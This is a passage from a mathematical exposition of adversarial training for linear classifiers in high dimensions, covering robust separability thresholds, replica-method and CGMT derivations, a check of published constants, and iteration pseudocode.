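$$\alpha_*=\max_{0\le\kappa<1}\ \frac{1-\kappa^2}{\mathbb E\bigl[(\varepsilon-s\kappa+G)_+^2\bigr]} .$$

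Turning the weights towards $\mu$ raises every margin on average, which shrinks the denominator. It also leaves a smaller share of the squared length, $1-\kappa^2$, for fitting the noise. The formula gives these thresholds:

| Centre length $s$ | $\varepsilon=0$ | $\varepsilon=0.5$ | $\varepsilon=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 3.70 | 1.51 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 20.7 | 5.98 | 2.10 |

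At $s=\varepsilon=1$ the attacker can move both centres to the origin, so no classifier has a robust accuracy above one half. Yet with fewer than 0.72 examples per weight, training finds weights that classify every training point correctly under attack.

### Vanishing centres and Gardner's capacity

The top row of the table is the limit of the formula as $s$ tends to zero with $\varepsilon$ fixed. The best cosine is then zero, and

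$$\alpha_*=\frac1{\mathbb E[(\varepsilon+G)_+^2]}=\frac1{(1+\varepsilon^2)\Phi(\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\,\varphi(\varepsilon)},$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard Gaussian density. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi's assumptions keep $s$ away from zero, so their theorem does not formally cover this case. It does have a simple meaning, though: the labels are coin flips that have nothing to do with the inputs.

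In 1988 the physicist Elizabeth Gardner asked how many randomly labelled patterns per weight a perceptron (a linear classifier) can store if every pattern must have at least a given margin. Using the non-rigorous replica method, she found the expression above, with the required margin in place of $\varepsilon$. An $\ell_2$ attack on unit-length weights lowers every margin by exactly $\varepsilon$, so withstanding the attack is the same condition as storing with margin $\varepsilon$. Her result therefore agrees, for every budget, with the limit of the formula derived from Gordon's theorem.

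A counting argument published by Thomas Cover in 1965 provides another check at $\varepsilon=0$. If $n$ inputs in general position in $d$ dimensions have random labels, a hyperplane through the origin separates them with probability

$$2^{1-n}\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

At $n=2d$ this probability is exactly one half for every $d$, and the transition around that point gets sharper as $d$ grows. For $d=100$, the probability is about 93 per cent at $n=180$ and 9 per cent at $n=220$. For $d=1000$, the same ratios of $n$ to $d$ give more than 99.99 per cent and less than 0.01 per cent.

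### Accuracy below the threshold

In the separable regime, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi apply the CGMT to the maximum-margin problem. For a general attack norm, the limits come from a scalar problem that minimises over three quantities (the component of the weights along $\mu$, their Euclidean length and their dual norm) and maximises over four multipliers. These three quantities are the only properties of the weights that enter the accuracy formulas.

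For $\ell_2$ attacks the scalar problem finds the largest margin $\varepsilon_*$ for which some cosine $\kappa$ satisfies

$$\alpha\,\mathbb E\bigl[(\varepsilon_*-s\kappa+G)_+^2\bigr]\le1-\kappa^2 .$$

This is the threshold formula solved for the budget at a given $\alpha$. The margin $\varepsilon_*$ is also the largest budget at which the data are robustly separable. With $s=1$ and one example per weight, $\varepsilon_*$ is about 0.77 and the cosine is about 0.53, so the standard accuracy is $\Phi(0.53)\approx0.70$ for every training budget below 0.77.

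The robust accuracy at $\varepsilon=0.5$ is only about 0.51, although every training point withstands that attack. The best possible value is $\Phi(0.5)\approx0.69$.

### Accuracy above the threshold

Above the threshold the loss function matters, and the scalar problem contains its Moreau envelope. For $\ell_2$ attacks it amounts to finding the stationary point of

$$\mathbb E\bigl[\mathcal M_{Vg}(\omega)\bigr]-\frac{b^2}{2\alpha V},\qquad \omega=sa+\sqrt{a^2+b^2}\,(G-\varepsilon),$$

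in $a$, $b$ and $V$, where $g$ is the loss and $V$ again measures how far one example can pull its own score. Setting the three derivatives to zero gives the self-consistent equations

$$b^2=\alpha V^2\,\mathbb E[\mathcal M'(\omega)^2],\qquad a=-\alpha Vs\,\mathbb E[\mathcal M'(\omega)],\qquad \sqrt{a^2+b^2}=\alpha V\,\mathbb E[(G-\varepsilon)\mathcal M'(\omega)] .$$

The equation for $b^2$ has the same form as in unpenalised regression. The component $a$ is positive because the loss decreases with the margin, which makes $\mathcal M'$ negative.

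In this regime Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi find that $\ell_2$ adversarial training improves standard accuracy, and that a larger training budget improves it further. A short argument shows where the improvement leads. Let $\bar m=\frac1n\sum_i y_ix_i$ be the average of the inputs after multiplication by their labels. A convex loss lies above its tangent at zero, so the average training loss is at least

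$$g(0)+g'(0)\bigl(\langle\bar m,w\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}\bigr).$$

Since $g'(0)$ is negative, a weight vector can improve on $w=0$ only if $\langle\bar m,w\rangle>\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}$. For $\ell_2$ attacks, the cosine between nonzero trained weights and $\bar m$ must therefore exceed $\varepsilon/\|\bar m\|_2$. The norm $\|\bar m\|_2$ tends to $\sqrt{s^2+1/\alpha}$. As the training budget $\varepsilon$ approaches this limit, the trained weights must align with $\bar m$, and above it training returns $w=0$.

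Classifying with $\bar m$ is the classical method of linear discriminant analysis. If every direction of $\mu$ is equally likely, no other method has a higher average accuracy on clean inputs, so adversarial training improves standard accuracy by approaching discriminant analysis. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi show that for $s=1$ the accuracy of discriminant analysis is $\Phi(\sqrt{\alpha/(1+\alpha)})$, which is 0.76 at $\alpha=1$. The standard accuracy of adversarial training at this $\alpha$ stays at 0.70 up to a training budget of 0.77, then rises to 0.76 as the budget approaches 1.41. When Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi compared the two methods under $\ell_2$ attacks, discriminant analysis had higher robust accuracy, usually by a small amount.

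### Differences between attack norms

Discriminant analysis does less well against other attacks. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi find that under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, for each $\alpha$, adversarial training has higher robust accuracy than discriminant analysis once the budget is large enough. Under $\ell_1$ attacks, the robust accuracy of discriminant analysis tends to zero. The attacker's power in this case depends on the largest weight, which for centres with Gaussian entries exceeds a typical weight by a factor that grows like $\sqrt{\log d}$.

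The effect of adversarial training on clean inputs also depends on the norm:

| Attack | Standard accuracy as the budget grows, separable data | Standard accuracy as the budget grows, non-separable data |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | unchanged | rises |
| $\ell_\infty$ | falls | rises, then falls |
| $\ell_1$ | falls | rises, then falls |

A larger budget lowers $\alpha_*$, so it can make a separable dataset non-separable. Under $\ell_\infty$ training, the classifier's standard accuracy can then fall, rise and fall again as the budget grows. The budget at which the second decline begins depends on $\alpha$.

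The dual norm is a plausible explanation. On separable data, the $\ell_1$ norm in the margin constraint favours weights concentrated on fewer features, while the Gaussian centres spread the signal over all of them. Once the data are no longer separable, the same norm limits how much noise the weights fit. This helps at small budgets, but at large budgets the norm suppresses features that carry useful signal.

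When the training and test budgets rise together, robust accuracy always falls for $\ell_2$ attacks. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, it falls almost linearly while the data are separable, but for some values of $\alpha$ it then increases for a while because the improvement in the trained weights outweighs the effect of the larger attack.

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi checked these curves in simulations with $d=400$ and centres with Gaussian entries, averaging 100 trials per point, and found nearly perfect agreement. For $\ell_1$ attacks they used a general convex solver, because the gradient of the dual norm has only one non-zero entry, which makes gradient descent extremely slow.

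Unlike the regression model, the classification model showed no double descent. Its standard accuracy fell steadily as $d/n$ increased, though at different rates on the two sides of the threshold.

### The norm inside the loss

Taheri and colleagues solved a closely related problem at about the same time. They add a ridge penalty $r\|w\|_2^2$ to the training loss, which guarantees a finite minimiser at every $\alpha$. With the logistic loss, letting $r$ tend to zero recovers the maximum-margin results. Their theory also covers more general feature correlations. It mainly requires the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix to stay between two positive constants, whereas Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi need $\mu$ to be an eigenvector of that matrix.

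The analysis also covers labels from a generalised linear model, $y=\psi(\langle w_\star,x\rangle)$, where $\psi$ may be random. Examples are the sign of the teacher's score and the labels of logistic regression.

The difficult part of the proof is the dual norm, which sits inside the loss at all $n$ training points and so cannot simply join the regulariser. Taheri and colleagues handle this by introducing one scalar $c$ for the amount that the attack subtracts from every margin. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack with budget $\tilde\varepsilon/\sqrt d$, the relevant part of the auxiliary problem becomes

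$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g(v_i-c)+\gamma\Bigl(\frac{\tilde\varepsilon}{\sqrt d}\|w\|_1-c\Bigr),$$

where $v_i$ is the clean margin of the $i$-th point and the multiplier $\gamma$ enforces the definition of $c$. The loss now separates into one term per training point, and the norm into one term per weight. Minimising over the margins produces the Moreau envelope of the loss. Minimising over the weights produces the envelope of the absolute value, together with the ridge penalty.

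At the solution, $\gamma=-\mathbb E[\mathcal M'(\omega)]$, where $\omega$ now stands for the argument of the envelope in this problem. This is the average steepness of the loss over the training points. Training against an $\ell_\infty$ attack thus acts like an $\ell_1$ penalty of strength $\tilde\varepsilon\gamma$. Xie and Huo found this relation to first order in a small budget, and here it is exact for any fixed budget. With uncorrelated features, the summary statistics of the trained weights match those of

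$$\mathrm{soft}\bigl(c_1H+c_2T;\,c_3\bigr),$$

where $T$ is a typical entry of the true vector after multiplication by $\sqrt d$, $H$ is independent Gaussian noise and $\mathrm{soft}(\cdot\,;c_3)$ denotes soft thresholding by $c_3$. The constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ come from a scalar problem in eight variables.

For $\ell_2$ attacks, Taheri and colleagues replace the norm with a squared norm, which adds one variable for a total of nine. With uncorrelated features, the nine variables reduce to four, and the result depends on the true vector only through its length. The angle between the trained and true weights then determines both errors. The training budget that minimises this angle is best for every test budget.

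### How close training comes to the best attainable error

With unlimited data, the training loss for the clusters is the average of $g(\langle\mu,w\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}+\|w\|_2G)$. Among weights of a given length, those that maximise $\langle\mu,w\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}$ have the lowest loss. For $\ell_2$ attacks, these weights point along $\mu$ for any training budget below $s$. This agrees with a theorem Taheri and colleagues proved for $s=1$, that the robust error under $\ell_2$ attacks converges to the lowest attainable value as $\alpha$ grows, for any training and test budgets between 0 and 1.

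For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the limiting weights are the cluster centre soft-thresholded at the training budget. Training at the test budget then gives the lowest robust error but raises the limiting standard error, from 0.159 to 0.170 at $\tilde\varepsilon=0.5$.

Taheri and colleagues computed the standard and robust errors at finite $\alpha$ for the hinge loss, a very small ridge penalty and Gaussian centres with $s=1$. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, both errors fell as $\alpha$ increased, with a second sharp drop just after the data ceased to be robustly separable. The robust error approached the best attainable value. At very small $\alpha$, the standard error was about the same for every training budget. Adversarial training reduced the standard error at intermediate $\alpha$ and increased it at very large $\alpha$, as the unlimited-data calculation predicts.

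At test budgets of 0.5 and 0.9, the best $\ell_\infty$ training budget was usually larger than the test budget, and the gap widened as examples became scarcer. Taheri and colleagues saw the same pattern on the MNIST handwritten digits. So when data are limited, training against the attack one expects is not optimal in general. Under $\ell_2$ attacks on the clusters, both errors kept falling as the training budget rose, as one would expect if the weights were turning towards $\bar m$.

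Adversarial training had much less effect when the sign of a linear teacher's score determined the labels. Taheri and colleagues found that it did not noticeably improve robust error at a fixed $\alpha$, while more data clearly reduced both errors. Even the teacher's own weights have a high robust error in that model.

For labels from a generalised linear model, Taheri and colleagues conjecture that a robust separability threshold exists for every attack budget. Without an attack, the threshold is known and lies above 2. They note that it could only decrease as the budget grows, since any hyperplane that withstands a stronger attack also withstands a weaker one.

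## The replica calculation for an adversarially trained classifier

Gordon's theorem replaces the training problem with a smaller random one. Statistical physicists derive the same scalar equations by treating the weights as the state of a physical system, the training objective as its energy, and training as cooling the system down. They carry out this calculation with the replica method, which is fairly short and shows where each term in the equations comes from, but is not a proof. Tanner and colleagues applied it to adversarial training.

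The simplest instance has independent standard Gaussian features, an $\ell_2$ attack and a ridge penalty. As in the teacher model described earlier, the label is the sign of the teacher's noisy score $u$. Training minimises

$$H(w)=\sum_{i=1}^n g\!\left(\frac{y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_2}{\sqrt d}\right)+\frac\lambda2\|w\|_2^2 .$$

### Where the method comes from

Gardner (1988) calculated the capacity of a perceptron from the volume of weight vectors that store a given set of patterns, using replicas to average the logarithm of that volume over the patterns. Krogh and Hertz, in *A simple weight decay can improve generalization* (1991), showed that a ridge penalty in a linear network suppresses components of the weights that the data do not determine, and that a well-chosen penalty also reduces the damage from label noise. In *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*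 (1992), Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby developed a general theory of learning at a temperature, in which a student learns from a teacher's examples and its error depends on the number of examples per weight.

*Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets* (Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues, 2021) gives a modern version of these equations for any convex loss and for correlated features. It also proves the equations with Gordon's theorem, and this proof gave many earlier replica results a rigorous basis. Adversarial training adds one pair of variables to the system.

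### A temperature for the training problem

Consider the probability distribution over weight vectors

$$p_\beta(w)=\frac{e^{-\beta H(w)}}{Z_\beta},\qquad Z_\beta=\int e^{-\beta H(w)}\,dw .$$

The distribution is broad when the inverse temperature $\beta$ is small, and it concentrates on the minimiser $\hat w$ as $\beta$ grows. The minimum of $H$ then dominates the normalising constant $Z_\beta$, known as the partition function, so $-\frac1{\beta d}\log Z_\beta$ tends to $H(\hat w)/d$.

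The calculation therefore needs the average of $\log Z_\beta$ over random training sets. Averaging $Z_\beta$ itself would be easier, but rare datasets can dominate that average. If $Z=e^X$, for instance, where $X$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, then $\log\mathbb E Z=\mu+s^2/2$, while the typical value of $\log Z$ is $\mu$. The replica method gets the right answer from integer powers of $Z$:

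$$\mathbb E\log Z=\lim_{k\to0}\frac{\mathbb E Z^k-1}{k}.$$

In the example, $\mathbb E Z^k=e^{k\mu+k^2s^2/2}$, and the limit is $\mu$. For an integer $k$, the power $Z_\beta^k$ is the partition function of $k$ copies of the weights, $w^1,\dots,w^k$, all trained on the same data. These copies are called replicas.

### Averaging over the data

The examples are independent, so the average of $Z_\beta^k$ contains the same factor $n$ times:

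$$\mathbb E Z_\beta^k=\int\prod_{a=1}^k dw^a\,e^{-\frac{\beta\lambda}2\|w^a\|^2}\;\Bigl(\mathbb E\prod_{a=1}^k e^{-\beta g(yz_a-\varepsilon\sqrt{P_a})}\Bigr)^{n}.$$

Here $z_a=\langle w^a,x\rangle/\sqrt d$ is the score of replica $a$ on a random input $x$, and $P_a=\|w^a\|^2/d$. For fixed weights, the noisy teacher score $u$ and the scores $z_1,\dots,z_k$ are jointly Gaussian. The factor in brackets therefore depends on the weights only through $P_a$ and the covariances $m_a=\frac1d\langle w_\star,w^a\rangle$ and $Q_{ab}=\frac1d\langle w^a,w^b\rangle$.

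Without an attack, $m_a$ and $Q_{ab}$ would be enough. The variable $P_a$ represents the norm that the attack introduces into the loss. Here $P_a$ equals $Q_{aa}$ and could be dropped, but keeping it separate makes the effect of the attack visible in the final equations. It also lets the same calculation cover the case where some features are easier to attack than others, in which $P_a$ and $Q_{aa}$ differ.

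The next step replaces the integral over $kd$ weights with an integral over these few overlaps. A delta function enforces the definition of each overlap, and its Fourier integral introduces one conjugate variable per overlap, marked with a hat. The weights then appear only in Gaussian integrals, and $\mathbb E Z_\beta^k$ takes the form $\int e^{d\,\Phi}$, where $\Phi$ depends on the overlaps and their conjugates. For large $d$, a stationary point of $\Phi$, called the saddle point, dominates the integral.

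### The replica-symmetric ansatz

The replicas are interchangeable, so it is natural to look for a saddle point at which they all look alike. The replica-symmetric ansatz sets

$$m_a=m,\qquad P_a=P,\qquad Q_{aa}=q+V,\qquad Q_{ab}=q\ \ (a\ne b),$$

and does the same for the conjugates. Two replicas are then a squared distance $2V$ per coordinate apart, so $V$ measures how widely $p_\beta$ spreads around its centre.

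Under this assumption each score splits into a shared and a private part, $z_a=\omega+\sqrt V\,\eta_a$. The shared part $\omega$ has variance $q$ and covariance $m$ with $u$, and the $\eta_a$ are independent standard Gaussians. (The split reproduces every covariance in the ansatz.) Given $u$ and $\omega$, the $k$ replicas are independent, and the factor in brackets becomes $\mathbb E[I^k]$ with

$$I=\int\frac{dx}{\sqrt{2\pi V}}\,\exp\Bigl(-\frac{(x-\omega)^2}{2V}-\beta g(yx-\varepsilon\sqrt P)\Bigr).$$

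Now $k$ is an ordinary parameter, and as it tends to zero, $\mathbb E[I^k]\approx1+k\,\mathbb E\log I$.

The replicas also interact through their conjugates, by a term proportional to $\hat q\,\|\sum_a w^a\|^2$. A Gaussian identity removes the interaction by introducing a random vector $\xi$ with independent standard Gaussian entries:

$$e^{\frac{\hat q}2\|\sum_a w^a\|^2}=\mathbb E_\xi\,e^{\sqrt{\hat q}\,\langle\xi,\sum_a w^a\rangle}.$$

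Each weight $w_j$ then has its own integral, with integrand $\exp\bigl(-\tfrac12(\beta\lambda+\hat V+\hat P)w_j^2+(\hat m\,w_{\star j}+\sqrt{\hat q}\,\xi_j)w_j\bigr)$. The variable $\hat V$ combines the conjugates of the diagonal and off-diagonal entries of $Q$.

### Cooling to the minimiser

As the temperature falls, the distribution narrows and $V$ shrinks like $1/\beta$. The limit exists after replacing $V$ by $V/\beta$, the conjugates $\hat m$, $\hat V$ and $\hat P$ by $\beta$ times themselves, and $\hat q$ by $\beta^2\hat q$. The exponent in $I$ is then $-\beta$ times the objective of a proximal operator, and for large $\beta$ the integral picks out its minimum. This minimum is the Moreau envelope of the shifted loss,

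$$\mathcal M(y,\omega)=\min_x\Bigl\{\frac{(x-\omega)^2}{2V}+g\bigl(yx-\varepsilon\sqrt P\bigr)\Bigr\}.$$

The limiting value of the training objective per weight is the stationary value of

$$m\hat m-\tfrac12\bigl(q\hat V-\hat qV\bigr)-\tfrac12P\hat P-\frac{\rho\hat m^2+\hat q}{2(\lambda+\hat V+\hat P)}+\alpha\,\mathbb E\,\mathcal M(y,\omega)$$

in all eight variables, with $y=\mathrm{sign}(u)$.

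### The eight equations

Let $x_*$ be the minimiser in the envelope, and let $f(y,\omega)=(x_*-\omega)/V$ be the proximal residual. Setting the derivative of the envelope's objective to zero gives $f=-y\,g'$, where $g'$ is the slope of the loss at $x_*$. So $f$ is the force with which one example pulls on its own score. Four of the eight derivatives then give the conjugates:

$$\hat m=\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi(\rho+\tau^2)}}\;\mathbb E\bigl[f\bigl(+1,\sqrt{q(1-\kappa^2)}\,Z\bigr)\bigr],\qquad \hat q=\alpha\,\mathbb E\bigl[f^2\bigr],$$

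$$\hat V=-\alpha\,\mathbb E\bigl[\partial_\omega f\bigr],\qquad \hat P=\frac{\alpha\varepsilon}{\sqrt P}\,\mathbb E\bigl[y f\bigr].$$

Here $Z$ is a standard Gaussian and $\kappa=m/\sqrt{(\rho+\tau^2)q}$ as before. The other four derivatives give

$$m=\frac{\rho\,\hat m}{\lambda+\hat V+\hat P},\qquad V=\frac1{\lambda+\hat V+\hat P},\qquad q=P=\frac{\rho\,\hat m^2+\hat q}{(\lambda+\hat V+\hat P)^2}.$$

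The first group depends on the loss and the labels, and the second on the penalty and the teacher weights. Training pulls the weights towards the teacher with strength $\hat m$, and each example's own noise pulls them in random directions with strength $\sqrt{\hat q}$. A restoring force of $\lambda+\hat V+\hat P$ per unit of weight opposes both pulls. The stiffness $\hat V$ comes from the curvature of the loss, which resists changes in scores that already fit. The balance between the pull towards the teacher and the restoring force determines the overlap $m$. The values of $q$ and $P$ also depend on the random pull, and $V$ is how far a unit of force moves a weight. In terms of these statistics, the trained weights look like $(\hat m w_\star+\sqrt{\hat q}\,\xi)/(\lambda+\hat V+\hat P)$.

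The loss depends on the teacher's noisy score only through its sign, so a small change in that score matters only at zero, where the label flips. The average in $\hat m$ therefore runs over inputs with $u=0$.

For the hinge loss, with $c=\varepsilon\sqrt P$, the force $f(+1,\omega)$ is $(1+c-\omega)/V$ clipped to $[0,1]$. The table gives the solution for $\alpha=2$, $\lambda=1$, $\rho=1$ and no label noise.

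| Quantity | Meaning | $\varepsilon=0$ | $\varepsilon=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $m$ | overlap with the teacher | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| $q=P$ | squared length per coordinate | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| $V$ | response of a weight to a unit force | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| $\hat m$ | pull towards the teacher | 1.47 | 1.58 |
| $\hat q$ | squared strength of the random pull | 1.17 | 1.74 |
| $\hat V$ | stiffness from the loss | 1.08 | 0.58 |
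| $\hat P$ | stiffness from the attack | 0 | 1.20 |

Here, adversarial training lowers the cosine with the teacher from 0.805 to 0.768. This raises the standard error from 0.202 to 0.221 and the robust error at test budget 0.5 from 0.443 to 0.456.

### A ridge penalty that training sets by itself

The variables $\lambda$ and $\hat P$ enter the equations only through their sum. This is no accident of the limit. Setting the gradient of $H$ to zero at a nonzero minimiser, for any finite dataset, gives

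$$\Bigl(\lambda+\frac{\alpha\varepsilon}{\sqrt P}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(-g'_i)\Bigr)\hat w=\frac1{\sqrt d}\sum_{i=1}^n(-g'_i)\,y_ix_i ,$$

where $g_i'$ is the slope of the loss at the attacked margin of the $i$-th training point and $P=\|\hat w\|^2/d$. Since $yf=-g'$, the second term in the bracket is $\hat P$ before taking the limit. The same $\hat w$ would minimise an ordinary training objective with ridge penalty $\lambda+\hat P$ and with the loss shifted by the constant $\varepsilon\sqrt P$.

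$\hat P$ is not chosen in advance but grows with the average steepness of the loss, like the $\ell_1$ penalty that $\ell_\infty$ training produces. It also grows as the weights shrink, because a norm pulls the weights towards zero with the same force at every length, whereas a fixed ridge penalty pulls in proportion to their length.

With the hinge loss, dividing the weights by $1+\varepsilon\sqrt P$ also absorbs the shift and recovers the standard hinge. The direction of $\hat w$ is therefore the same as in ordinary training with ridge penalty $(\lambda+\hat P)(1+\varepsilon\sqrt P)$. In the example this penalty is $2.20\times1.37\approx3.0$, so the attack has roughly tripled the ridge penalty, which is more than is needed when the labels are noiseless.

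This shortcut is specific to the hinge loss, because shifting the logistic loss is not equivalent to rescaling it. In general, the training budget can matter even when $\lambda$ is carefully tuned. In the isotropic model, Tanner and colleagues chose the $\lambda$ that minimized the standard error at each $\alpha$, and the minimum error still depended on the budget.

### Checking the constant

The published formulas for $\hat P$ differ. The derivation above gives the factor $+\varepsilon/\sqrt P$. The main theorem of Tanner and colleagues has $-\varepsilon/(2\sqrt P)$, their appendices have $+\varepsilon/(2\sqrt P)$, and the 2024 preprint by Vilucchio and colleagues has $2\varepsilon/\sqrt P$. All three published versions use the denominator $\lambda+\hat V+\hat P$.

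A linear loss, $g(t)=-t$, settles the matter because both sides of the comparison have closed forms. Every example then pulls with force 1, so $\hat q=\alpha$, $\hat V=0$ and $\hat P=\alpha\varepsilon/\sqrt P$. The equation for $q$ gives

$$\sqrt q=\frac{C-\alpha\varepsilon}{\lambda},\qquad C^2=\alpha+\frac{2\alpha^2\rho}{\pi(\rho+\tau^2)} .$$

We can also minimise the objective directly, without replicas. It is $-\langle v,w\rangle+n\varepsilon\|w\|/\sqrt d+\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2$ with $v=\sum_iy_ix_i/\sqrt d$. Its minimiser points along $v$ and has length $(\|v\|-n\varepsilon/\sqrt d)/\lambda$. By the law of large numbers, $\|v\|/\sqrt d$ tends to $C$, so the result agrees with the replica calculation.

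For $\alpha=2$, $\varepsilon=0.5$, $\lambda=\rho=1$ and no label noise, the correct value of $\sqrt q$ is 1.13. The factor $\varepsilon/(2\sqrt P)$ would give 1.63, the factor $2\varepsilon/\sqrt P$ would give 0.13, and the negative sign would give 2.63.

The factor of one half arises because Tanner and colleagues, in their proof, enforce the definition of $P$ with a term $\hat P\|w\|^2$, without the usual $\tfrac12$. With that convention $\varepsilon/(2\sqrt P)$ is right, but the denominator has to be $\lambda+\hat V+2\hat P$. (In the main text they also scale the teacher weights so that $m$ loses its factor $\rho$, which makes no difference when $\rho=1$.) Their simulations at $d=1000$ agree well with the predicted curves, so the errors are probably only in the printed formulas.

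For the linear loss, the minimiser is $w=0$ if $\varepsilon\ge C/\alpha$. The same threshold applies to any convex loss with a negative slope at zero, by the tangent argument used for the Gaussian clusters. For noiseless labels at $\alpha=2$, the threshold is about 1.07.

### Solving the equations numerically

For most losses the equations have no closed-form solution, but they are easy to iterate. One guesses $m$, $q$, $V$ and $P$, computes the four conjugates from them, uses the conjugates to update the guess, and repeats. Taheri and colleagues solved their scalar problem by iterating its saddle-point equations, and Loureiro and colleagues recommend the same for theirs. Damping, which moves only part of the way to the new values at each step, is a common precaution against oscillation.

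The margin $y\omega$ of a point left out of training is distributed as $\sqrt q\,(\kappa|Z_1|+\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}\,Z_2)$, where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent standard Gaussians, so every average reduces to an integral over one or two Gaussian variables.

```
input:  alpha, eps, lambda, rho, tau, loss g, damping eta in (0,1], tol
start:  q = P = 1,  V = 1,  m = 0.5*sqrt(rho)
repeat
    c     = eps*sqrt(P)
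    kappa = m / sqrt((rho + tau^2)*q)
    h(t)  = (x - t)/V,  where x minimises (x - t)^2/(2V) + g(x - c)

    T     = sqrt(q)*(kappa*|Z1| + sqrt(1 - kappa^2)*Z2)
    m_hat = alpha*sqrt(2/(pi*(rho + tau^2)))
                 * E[ h(sqrt(q*(1 - kappa^2))*Z1) ]
    q_hat = alpha*E[ h(T)^2 ]
    V_hat = -alpha*E[ h'(T) ]
    P_hat = alpha*eps/sqrt(P)*E[ h(T) ]

    D     = lambda + V_hat + P_hat
    new   = ( rho*m_hat/D,                    # m
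              (rho*m_hat^2 + q_hat)/D^2,      # q
              1/D,                            # V
              (rho*m_hat^2 + q_hat)/D^2 )     # P
    step  = new - (m, q, V, P)
    (m, q, V, P) = (m, q, V, P) + eta*step
until every entry of step is below tol in size
return  m, q, P
```

In the hinge example with $\varepsilon=0.5$, undamped iteration from $q=0.5$, $V=0.5$ and $\kappa=0.75$ gives $q=0.500$, $0.535$, $0.546$ and $0.548$, and converges to $0.549$. Convergence slows as the budget approaches the threshold at which the weights vanish. With the linear loss, each undamped step multiplies a small error in $\sqrt P$ by $\alpha\varepsilon/C$, which is $0.94$ at $\alpha=2$ and $\varepsilon=1$.

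### What the calculation leaves unproved

Three steps of the derivation are unjustified. First, it computes $\mathbb EZ^k$ for positive integers $k$ and then uses the resulting formula for real $k$ near zero, although a function's values at the positive integers do not determine its values elsewhere. Second, it takes $d\to\infty$ before $k\to 0$, whereas the definition requires the opposite order. Third, it assumes that the relevant saddle point is replica-symmetric.

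Convexity makes the last assumption plausible. Replica symmetry typically fails when the energy has many valleys, because two replicas can sit in the same valley or in different ones, and their overlap takes several values. A convex $H$ has only one valley. With $\lambda>0$, the density $p_\beta$ is strongly log-concave, so the Brascamp–Lieb inequality bounds the variance of $\langle a,w\rangle$ under $p_\beta$ by $\|a\|^2/(\beta\lambda)$ for any fixed vector $a$. For a given dataset, the overlap $\frac1d\langle w_\star,w\rangle$ therefore varies by at most about $\sqrt{\rho/(\beta\lambda d)}$, which vanishes as $d$ grows.

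The other two steps have no such simple defence. The published proofs avoid them by deriving the equations in a different way.

### Proof by message passing

Approximate message passing is a family of iterative algorithms for problems with random matrices. Tanner and colleagues build one whose fixed points are minimisers of the adversarial objective. For isotropic features it comes down to

$$\omega^t=\frac{Xw^t}{\sqrt d}-V^tf^{t-1},\qquad w^{t+1}=\frac{\hat V^t\,w^t+X^\top f^t/\sqrt d}{\lambda+\hat V^t+\hat P^t},$$

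where $X$ is the data matrix and $f^t$ contains the proximal residuals at $\omega^t$. The algorithm recomputes the scalars $V^t$, $\hat V^t$, $P^t$ and $\hat P^t$ at every step from averages over the current vectors. At a fixed point, $\omega+Vf=Xw/\sqrt d$, so the proximal values are the actual training scores, and the second equation reduces to the zero-gradient condition for $H$.

The term $-V^tf^{t-1}$, called the Onsager correction, makes the algorithm analysable. The weights $w^t$ have already been fitted to the training points, so the raw score of a point partly reflects its own earlier influence on the weights. The correction removes that part, so the entries of $\omega^t$ behave like scores of fresh inputs, which are Gaussian and have covariance $m$ with the teacher's score.

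A scalar recursion called state evolution tracks these quantities at each step. Rangan introduced this general form of the algorithm in 2011, and Javanmard and Montanari proved in 2013 that state evolution is exact as the dimension grows. For the adversarial problem, the recursion is the loop in the pseudocode with $\eta=1$. The eight equations describe its fixed point, and the argument never uses a fractional number of replicas.

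The theorem of Javanmard and Montanari covers any fixed number of iterations in the limit of large $d$. Reaching the minimiser also requires letting the number of iterations grow and showing that the iterates approach $\hat w$. Tanner and colleagues establish what the algorithm returns if it converges, but not that it always converges. In a second argument, they fix $P$ and $\hat P$, which makes the problem an ordinary one with a shifted loss and a larger ridge penalty. The theorem of Loureiro and colleagues, which rests on Gordon's inequality, then gives the other six equations.

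### The same equations from the CGMT

Applying the CGMT directly gives the eight equations without assuming that any algorithm converges. For teacher labels, the theorem requires splitting the weights into a part along the teacher, of length $a\sqrt d$, and a perpendicular part, of length $b\sqrt d$. The perpendicular part multiplies a Gaussian matrix independent of the labels. As in the regression problem, a multiplier $v$ enforces the definition of the scores. The theorem's convexity condition holds because $g(yz-\varepsilon\|w\|/\sqrt d)$ is jointly convex in the score $z$ and the weights.

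Optimising the auxiliary problem over the directions of $v$ and of the perpendicular part of $w$, as in regression, leaves only scalars. Let $\chi\sqrt d$ be the length of $v$, and let $\sigma$ be the extra scalar that turns a norm into a sum of squares. The limit is

$$\max_{\chi\ge 0}\ \min_{a,\;b\ge0,\;\sigma>0}\Bigl\{\frac{\chi\sigma}2-\chi b+\frac\lambda2(a^2+b^2)+\alpha\,\mathbb E\,\mathcal M(y,as+bZ)\Bigr\},$$

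where $s$ is the standardised noiseless score of the teacher and the envelope has $V=\sigma/\chi$ and $P=a^2+b^2$. Only four scalars remain because $a$ and $b$ already determine the norm inside the loss.

Its stationarity conditions are the replica equations in other variables, where $q=a^2+b^2$, $m=\sqrt\rho\,a$, and $\hat m$, $\hat V$ and $\hat P$ are defined as before.

| Derivative with respect to | Condition | Replica equation |
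|---|---|---|
| $\sigma$ | $\chi^2=\alpha\,\mathbb E[f^2]$ | $\hat q=\chi^2$ |
| $\chi$ | $\sigma=b$, so $b=V\chi$ | $q-m^2/\rho=V^2\hat q$ |
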